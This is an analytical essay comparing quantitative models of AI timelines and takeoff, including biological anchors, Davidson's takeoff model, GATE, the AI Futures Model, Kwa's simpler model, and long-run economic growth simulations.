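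The growth rate needs a distribution too. If the two rates in the table are equally likely, the chance of crossing the threshold within four years falls from 50 to 33 percent, and the median wait is 5.3 years. Cotra's model had a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for some of the trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, concluded that these single values made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

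### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, keeps Cotra's distribution of training compute requirements and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. It also treats the threshold as a range, from AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Davidson calls the period between these two points takeoff, and he wanted to know how long it would last.

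Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to replace every person who does the task with a copy of the AI. The 20 percent level corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and workers receive roughly half of it. Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent as a starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless vehicles could account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent the effects might already be transformative.

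His median estimate is that full automation requires 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. His best guess for the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In the central case, AI therefore reaches 20 percent automation at about 10^32 operations.

The time to cross the gap depends on how fast software efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run grow. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Without help from AI, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth then slows to about 0.4, because the leading developer can't keep taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years, a figure Davidson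 then refines in several steps.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Average growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks, no help from AI | 12 |
| AI also helps with research and raises economic output | 5 |
| Uncertain inputs, with a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy | 3 |

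Feedback makes the largest difference, cutting takeoff from twelve years to five. AI labour speeds up software and hardware research, which is modelled with a version of the research equation. It also raises economic output, which increases the money available for training. The next training run is therefore larger and produces AI that automates more tasks.

The simulated takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's own range is wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he wanted to allow for sudden advances that the model can't represent and for delays in training and deploying AI that it leaves out.

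The model also links the date of full automation to the speed of takeoff. If AI capable of every task needs only two orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap can't be four. When the requirement is low, the leading developer also starts to cross the gap while using a small share of the world's chips, so it can cover much of the distance by using more of them. A modeller who draws the requirement and the gap independently will produce some runs that are impossible and too many in which AI arrives early but spreads slowly.

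The median date for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model. Both models use the same requirements, so the ten-year difference comes from help from AI, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of using huge amounts of computation to run AI that is not quite good enough on its own.

The results of Davidson's model depend on the assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train such an AI in 2020, and that better algorithms reduce that amount. The model doesn't include data as a separate input. It can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will become better than people at persuasion or deception. Those abilities may matter more in a simulation of catastrophic risk than the share of tasks automated.

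### GATE

GATE has modules for computation, automation and production. The simulated economy reinvests part of its output in computation.

GATE's default requirement for automating every task is Cotra's 10^36.5, which raises two problems. Cotra was estimating the requirement for transformative AI, while GATE's tasks include all economically useful work, both physical and cognitive. Cotra's figure also assumes 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to the start of 2025. Epoch AI mentions no correction for this difference when explaining the default. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, the same requirement in 2025 units would be about 10^34.

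#### Computation

In the first module, money can buy chips, hardware research or software research. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. Chips wear out at 30 percent a year, and the heat they give off limits the world to 2 × 10^38 operations a year.

The cost of adding chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. With GATE's default settings, enlarging the world's stock of chips by a tenth in one year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs ten times the normal price. Spending alone therefore can't bring the threshold forward very far.

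#### Automation

The second module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI automates. By default, this share rises by 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude of effective compute, from 10 percent at about 10^30.5 to 100 percent at 10^36.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has only weak evidence for the width of this compute range, which is one of the most important parameters.

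Developers can also make an AI more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. By default, two orders of magnitude of extra compute per task in *GATE* can replace one order of magnitude of training compute, up to a maximum of 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. Tasks that AI can do only with this extra compute are more expensive to automate until a larger training run lowers the cost.

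Even after an AI has been trained to do a task, running it takes compute. Matching one human worker takes 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest, a figure based on the human brain. Epoch AI estimates that 10^28 operations a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025, enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Even an AI that could do every task would have replaced very few people in the most demanding work in 2025. Simulations that switch the whole economy over to AI when training compute reaches a threshold leave out this limit on the compute available to run it.

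#### Production and investment

The third module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital to produce output. In a review for Epoch AI, economist Ben Golub describes how GATE lets labour accumulate through investment, as machines and buildings do. As in the growth models above, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, here with an elasticity of about 0.6.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models an imaginary planner who decides how much the world consumes and invests to maximise the average household's lifetime benefit. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually automate every task. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth paying a great deal to bring full automation forward. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. By comparison, Stargate, the data-centre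 project of OpenAI and its partners, had commitments of $500 billion.

In GATE, economic growth accelerates long before AI reaches the requirement for full automation. World output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. On the default ramp, that happens at about 10^31.8, more than four orders of magnitude below the requirement. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. If GATE's economics is roughly right, a threshold meant to mark an economic transformation should therefore be well below the requirement for full automation.

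#### The optional settings

Epoch AI added three options that make the results less extreme. One weakens the incentive to do research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their research.

With the second option, the planner is unsure how much of the economy AI can automate. Suppose the planner gives a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it reaches all tasks. Once AI passes 50 percent, the planner rules out the first possibility, and the paper's formula raises the chances of the other two to 60 and 40 percent. This uncertainty delays investment, even though automation in the simulation always reaches the highest share the planner considered possible.

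The third option concerns workers whose tasks AI takes over. By default they move at once to the remaining human tasks, and the alternative assumes that nobody can move. Real labour markets are somewhere between the two. If AI has automated half of all tasks and AI labour is unlimited, the economy's effective labour can rise 5.8-fold when workers can move but only 2.9-fold when they cannot.

Potlogea and Ho found that the first option barely changes the initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent, reduces investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above actual spending. With all three options on, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year around full automation.

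#### What GATE cannot forecast

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecast, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. Potlogea and Ho call the default growth rate of 23 percent for 2027 "extremely unlikely". Epoch AI also expects the model's predictions to be poor near full automation and afterwards. In the simulation, training stops at full automation because there is nothing left to automate, although a more capable AI could presumably do things that people cannot.

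GATE doesn't determine which tasks AI will automate first, and it assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without waiting for robots. Since a single planner makes every decision, there are no competing companies and no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. GATE also holds technology outside AI constant, which probably makes growth too slow. Some AI researchers consider the model far too conservative because it doesn't allow software to improve rapidly while the economy isn't growing.

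The training run needed to cross the threshold may also be very hard to carry out, a problem that a single index of effective compute does not show. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs of more than 10^28 to 10^31 operations. With the default settings, reaching the 10^36.5 threshold takes at least 10^30 physical operations, even if software has reached its ceiling and extra computation at run time helps as much as it can.

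In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI still described calibrating GATE with real-world data as future work. For now, GATE seems more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting when a threshold will be reached.

### How newer inputs move the dates

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. According to Alexander, both assumed growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data for the years after 2020 showed 10.7-fold growth, combining 3.6-fold from physical computation with threefold from algorithms. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the observed rate.

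Roughly three quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Cotra's estimate was based on image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple gains.

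John Crox put newer figures into the Full Takeoff Model in 2025 and got full automation in about 2030, compared with 2040 under Davidson's original best-guess settings. Epoch AI's growth figures, to which Alexander attributes the change, moved the date only to late 2034. Roughly half of the change came from lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32. Crox replaced the brain-based requirement with one based on existing AI. He estimated that the AI of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then added Davidson's gap to the effective compute of those systems.

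*AI Futures Model* (December 2025 update) describes the same shift. It puts the revised Full Takeoff Model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and reports that GATE's median settings give 2034.

The date from GATE is hard to interpret. GATE's default for software progress is 70 percent a year, well below recent estimates. Epoch AI chose it because progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks, the same reason Cotra lowered the figure in 2020. The low default would make the crossing too late, but the default planner also spends far more on AI than the world actually does, which would make it too early. These errors may partly cancel, but that is not a good reason to trust the date.

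### The evidence for a brain-based requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of danger from advanced AI, considered Cotra's whole method unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. His distrust of the anchors seems justified. An estimate of the brain's computation indicates roughly how much an evolved brain needs for human intelligence, but an artificial network may need far more or far less, and nobody has measured the ratio. The evolutionary anchor is even weaker, because most of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms.

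Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and a model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it adds no evidence, since the estimate still rests on a single comparison with the brain.

The better argument for the method is its forecasting record, which *AI Futures Model* calls surprisingly good. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Few people at the time expected it so soon. Hans Moravec's record is more mixed. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

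Moravec's first date is the only one of these that has passed, and it was wrong. The others seem accurate because they match what many forecasters now expect, which is weaker support than an event that has happened. Cotra's report predicted that AI would improve through larger training runs and would do so fairly smoothly, and both predictions have largely come true since 2020. This supports using computation as an index, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the threshold is 10^32 or 10^36, because no developer has trained anything near that size.

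The effect of an error in the compute requirement depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of four orders of magnitude shifts the date when the threshold is crossed by about four years. Davidson expected growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once developers could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, and at that rate the same error shifts the date by ten years. A rough comparison with the brain may be good enough for a simulation in which growth stays fast, but it is a poor basis for one in which investment slows before the threshold is crossed. The AI Futures Project no longer uses this comparison and instead infers the requirement from AI's performance on coding tasks.

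## Simulations with the threshold set by what AI can do

That inference is the core of the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised several times in 2026. The model still measures capability in effective compute, but its main threshold is the level at which AI could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Its forecasters, chiefly Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each choose their settings, run many simulations with random draws, and adjust the results using their judgement.

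### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

The model has five milestones, which *AI Futures Model* defines by comparison with people.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do all of a leading AI company's coding, as productively as its human programmers would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also direct research as well as a staff in which everyone matches the company's best researcher |
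| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at those tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

The definitions also limit how much computation the AI may use. An Automated Coder may use up to 5 percent of the company's computation, and a Superhuman AI Researcher may use up to 1 percent for directing research. If AI could replace a company's programmers in 2031 but couldn't do so within the 5 percent limit until 2035, the model would date the Automated Coder to 2035. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation at a large technology company. Automating any tenth of those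 jobs must take no more than half of the country's AI computation.

The last two milestones have the weakest basis. The model simulates AI research and converts the result into general ability, which its documentation describes as "very rough". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that matches every kind of expert as just another advance in AI research. People who expect slow progress usually dispute that step, because AI may need data from other fields that faster AI research can't supply. A simulation of the wider economy should therefore not assume that the later milestones follow the earlier ones as quickly as they do in this model.

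### Coding and research taste

Research in the model takes two skills, coding and research taste. Coding determines how fast a company can build and run experiments. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, and it determines how much the company gains from each experiment.

Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the company divides its programmers and AI labour among the tasks as efficiently as possible. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.33. By default, the model takes the square root of total coding labour, so a hundred times as much labour makes coding ten times as fast. It combines this labour with the computation available for experiments, which becomes the bottleneck as coding gets faster. The tightness of this bottleneck is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90 percent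 range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste and uses the result in the research equation from growth theory to calculate how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the cycle repeats.

The model assumes that a researcher whose taste is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If the company's best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is 9.3 standard deviations above the median and gets about 51 times as much from each experiment. Thomas Kwa, whose simpler model appears below, had no idea whether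 the scale holds that far above the median. The forecasters' evidence for the scale is a survey of twelve people, whose answers fit it within the human range.

Once AI does all the coding, better coding helps less and less, and further acceleration depends mainly on taste. If computation stays fixed and each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^m, progress accelerates by itself when m exceeds b, the exponent that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio m/b therefore plays the same role as the returns parameter r. Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for b, which give a ratio of 0.79, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. Because the inputs are uncertain, m still exceeds b in 38 percent of the simulations.

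AI can reach superintelligence through growth in computing power even when improvements in research taste alone aren't enough. With Lifland's settings, AI gets from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of simulations and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland raises the three-year figure to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

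### Why the automation curve levels off at 105 percent

The AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. An ordinary S-curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so people would always do some of the coding better than AI. The project considers this unrealistic and lets the curve level off above 100 percent, at 105 by default. The curve then reaches 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute, and the share is capped there.

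The last 5 percent of coding tasks matters because the tasks left to humans limit total coding labour. With the model's elasticity, unlimited AI labour on 95 percent of tasks can raise total coding labour at most 89-fold, and on 99 percent at most 1,000-fold. At 100 percent this limit disappears, and coding labour depends only on how much AI the company can run.

The exact height of the ceiling is harder to defend, and Kwa calls 105 percent somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a twelvefold rise in effective compute takes the curve from 50 to 73 percent of its ceiling. Getting from the middle of the curve to full automation then takes about 3.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute with a ceiling of 105 percent, and 5.0 with a ceiling of 101 percent. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, the lower ceiling delays full automation by about a year and a half. With a ceiling of exactly 100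 percent, full automation never happens. The choice of ceiling matters less if the modeller first decides how much effective compute full automation requires and then fits the curve to that point, as the forecasters originally did.

### Placing the threshold by time horizon

In December 2025, the forecasters used the time horizon at an 80 percent chance of success to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. METR measures time horizons with a set of mostly coding tasks. The forecasters converted METR's trend over time into a relation between the horizon and effective compute, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and found the effective compute at which the trend reaches it.

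Kokotajlo and Lifland found it hard to say what horizon would be enough. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. His estimate was three years of human work, and Lifland's median was about 125 years.

A second difficulty is that the horizon may get easier to double as it grows. In the model, each doubling requires d times as much growth in effective compute as the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially when effective compute does. The median setting is 0.92, so each doubling requires 8 percent less growth than the last. The table compares these two values of d for an AI whose horizon starts at one hour and takes four months to double the first time, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and steady growth in effective compute.

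| Horizon required | Months needed if d = 1 | Months needed if d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 23 |
| 1 year | 44 | 30 |
| 3 years | 50 | 32 |
| 125 years | 72 | 39 |
| Infinite | never | 50 |

When d is 0.92, requiring the Automated Coder to have a horizon of three years instead of one hardly changes the wait. Requiring 125 years instead of one adds more than two years to the wait when d is 1. The increase would be larger in the full model because growth in computation slows during the 2030s.

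This helps explain Kwa's finding that changing d can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's own check, switching to an exponential trend moved the date by only five years, to 2034, probably because Kokotajlo required a far shorter horizon. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI, even the exponential trend reached the Automated Coder in 2030.

The forecasters revised their settings in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. After seeing new data from METR, both forecasters also shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032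 to mid-2030.

The threefold cut in the threshold probably mattered less than Kokotajlo's other change. In the example with d at 0.92, the two changes together bring the crossing forward by about 15 months, and the lower threshold accounts for only about 3 of them. Still, it is uncomfortable that a forecaster's impression of one AI system could move the threshold by a factor of three in a few months.

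### The dispute over accelerating horizons

The accelerating trend goes back to an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. That model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It gave about 45 percent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the model.

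titotal's main target was the shape of this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, then all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite on a date that depends neither on today's horizon nor on the one required. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

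The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it also confirms that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings speed up. The original simulations fixed the second number at 10 percent, with no uncertainty.

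titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that the data allow many futures, and they defend acceleration mainly on theoretical grounds. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, at least if the horizon measures how long the tasks take people. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, then the trend must eventually outrun any exponential. They also argue that long tasks depend mostly on planning and on noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks require.

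The infinite-horizon argument seems right about where the trend ends, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow exponentially for years and then jump. Kokotajlo accepts that a sudden jump is another way to model the same idea, and points out that a forecaster unsure when the jump would happen would still get a fairly smooth curve.

On another point, titotal found a clear error in the earlier model's code. When run backwards, the model implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3 to 30 percent. The code interpolated the logarithm of the speed-up, but Lifland had meant it to use the logarithm of (speed-up − 1). Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, the faulty version gives 3.06 and the intended version gives 1.87.

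Fixing this error moved the median date nine months later. Further corrections, some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and some from the forecasters themselves, helped move Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given acceleration more than 45 percent weight.

In the December 2025 model with median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the accelerating version of the earlier model. About two of those years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, partly because the earlier model left out the growing difficulty of software research. Slower growth in computation and staff adds about a year, as do the limits on computation for experiments and the new estimates of the time horizon trend.

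### The uplift calculation

Nobody could settle the required horizon or the shape of the trend, so the group looked for other ways to place the threshold. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two: the labour uplift AI gives programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company.

They now prefer uplift because it is easier to estimate how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than how long its time horizon would be or how much money it would earn. They also expect uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons, so the forecast depends less on assumptions about acceleration. The main advantage of time horizons is that researchers can measure them more easily.

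The calculation tracks uplift minus 1, the quantity Lifland had meant to use in the earlier model. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

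The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder is 32 | 4.95 | 25 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.66 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.89 | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 |

The full model's median result is an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. The choice makes only four months' difference.

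Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it conflicts. The low end of a METR study is an uplift of 1.04, but METR thinks the study is biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean was 4. Kokotajlo estimates 2. The Automated Coder's predicted arrival differs by more than two and a half years between uplifts of 1.04 and 4.

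The doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for the unusually capable model the staff were using by April lengthens that to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo assumes the staff overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would not change the doubling time much. A bigger problem is that the first survey's figure is a median among people chosen because they used Anthropic's coding tool heavily, while the second's is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

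The amount of code that people produce also leaves it unclear whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, they could now be coding 4.2 to 23 times as fast per hour, depending on how easily extra code can substitute for their other work. The top of that range is above Kokotajlo's threshold of 20.

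The same data give a narrower estimate of a researcher's total output, which is between 2.75 and 3.07 times its former level across that whole range. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code and may write more lines for the same result. These figures measure the uplift for all of a researcher's work, but the calculation needs the uplift for coding alone.

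A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised the more basic objection that uplift measures how fast people work with AI, while an Automated Coder has to work without them. Even a very large uplift might depend on the little that people still contribute. The full model partly addresses this. It uses today's uplift and its growth rate to set the shape of the automation curve, and the Automated Coder arrives when that curve reaches 100 percent. The assumption that people will eventually become unnecessary therefore comes from the curve's ceiling of 105 percent, not from the uplift data.

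### Revenue and the August forecasts

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's yearly revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the score currently rises by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expects slower growth soon and uses a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. The forecasters must then guess how much a company would earn when it has just built an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company devotes to customers, neither of which measures capability.

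All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing the uplift settings. All three methods also use the same projections for computation and staff.

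Each forecaster combined the methods using their own weights and then adjusted the result. For their August dates for the Automated Coder, they assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
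| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than the uplift calculation, mostly because uplift grows faster in the full model as coding approaches full automation. The two forecasters differ far more on late dates than on early ones. Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance to dates after April 2030, while Lifland gives the same chance to dates after October 2070, so a simulation that runs for decades would look very different depending on whose distribution it used. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised these forecasts, moving even the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 after new estimates of AI's effect on research were higher than expected from the model.

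### A simpler model in which automation is never complete

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa found it very complex and in February 2026 published a model with eight, which METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes. It doesn't use time horizons, and it treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work. Software improves according to the research equation, with human labour multiplied by the uplift, 1/(1 − f). Here f is the automation share of AI research as a whole, which depends on effective compute, E:

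f = 1/(1 + (E_half/E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation rises with capability. The equation is simpler when written as f/(1 − f) = (E/E_half)^v, where f/(1 − f) is the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. This ratio is 1 at 50 percent automation, 99 at 99 percent, and 999 at 99.9 percent. Full automation would require an infinite ratio, so some tasks always remain for people.

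In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37.5 percent of the tasks in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85. The ratio of automated to human tasks therefore grows 2.7-fold whenever effective compute grows 17-fold, and reaching 99 percent automation requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the thirteenfold yearly growth that Kwa assumes for the start of 2026, that would take roughly 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. Growth in computation slows after 2029 in the model, and the median date across all the simulations is 2032.

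Most of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates everything, no task can substitute for another, and capability doesn't accelerate unless its inputs do. The simulations still give a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035. A model can therefore produce a transformation in the 2030s even if it assumes that AI will never do all the work of AI research. One simplification is less cautious, because it lets enough computation make up for any shortage of labour.

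The date depends most on b, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v, the speed of automation. If b is 0.9, the median date moves to 2034. Slow automation delays it beyond 2036 only if raising automation from 50 to 73 percent takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. How the model divides credit between labour and computation has little effect, because both grow rapidly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

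That conclusion seems too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and whose inputs are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses". The two models' forecasts are also not independent, because Kwa took his model's main components from the larger one. Lifland thought the simulations gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's results.

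Kwa and Lifland also disagreed about whether uplift could already rule out the latest dates. Kwa argued that if AI did at most 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, an automation curve that steep would reach 95 percent before about 2045, so the AI Futures Model's date of 2049 already looked too late. Lifland thought the evidence on current uplift, and on the kind of curve it follows, was too limited to support this. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on earlier years, but AI automated too little research before 2025 to provide much data.

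## Long-run simulations of the economy and of catastrophic risk

The AI Futures Model and its simpler alternative model AI research in detail and leave out most of the rest of the world. Other models simulate the whole economy, or humanity's chance of survival, over years, decades or centuries, with AI as one input among several. They tend to treat the threshold crudely, for example by drawing the date it is crossed at random, and model what happens afterwards in more detail. Over a long simulated period, these later events can easily affect the results more than the crossing date does.

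### Explosive growth without AI

A long-run model can produce an economic explosion without including AI. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) presented the model of accelerating growth with random shocks described earlier. The model's only variable is the world's total output, so it has no capability index or threshold. Roodman found that the shocks change the date of the explosion but don't prevent it.

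A modeller can set the threshold as a rate of output growth. Standard forecasts have world output growing by 3 percent a year or less, so annual growth of 30 percent would be at least ten times as fast. Davidson reported in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance of growth that fast by 2043, four years before its median date for infinite output.

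According to Roodman (2026), most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The model's randomness should put only about a fifth of observations in that range. The fit may be this close because estimates of output in the distant past are smoother than the real history was. The model also fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly. Roodman thinks a version with several variables might fit it better. If the model also includes natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, but an explosion can end in collapse.

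Anyone adding an AI threshold to a long-run simulation should check whether growth in the baseline already accelerates. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a future growth explosion, so adding a boost from AI to his curve would count the same effect twice.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two futures for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace any worker or researcher. One AI agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production, or of 1 to 20 in research. Output in Agent World is

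Y = K^0.35 [A(H + ωN)]^0.65

Here K is ordinary capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. N is zero in Tool World, while in Agent World it depends on how much AI hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Sytsma lets the number of agents per unit vary by a factor of 1,000, because nobody knows how much computation an AI worker will need.

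The threshold in this model is a date rather than a level of capability. Each simulation draws a "takeoff year" at random from 2026 to 2030, after which cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents that each unit can run. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year, to about 4 percent of its original level by 2045. By then, each unit can run 26 times as many agents as in 2025 if this effect is at the strongest level Sytsma allows, but only 38 percent more if it is at the weakest.

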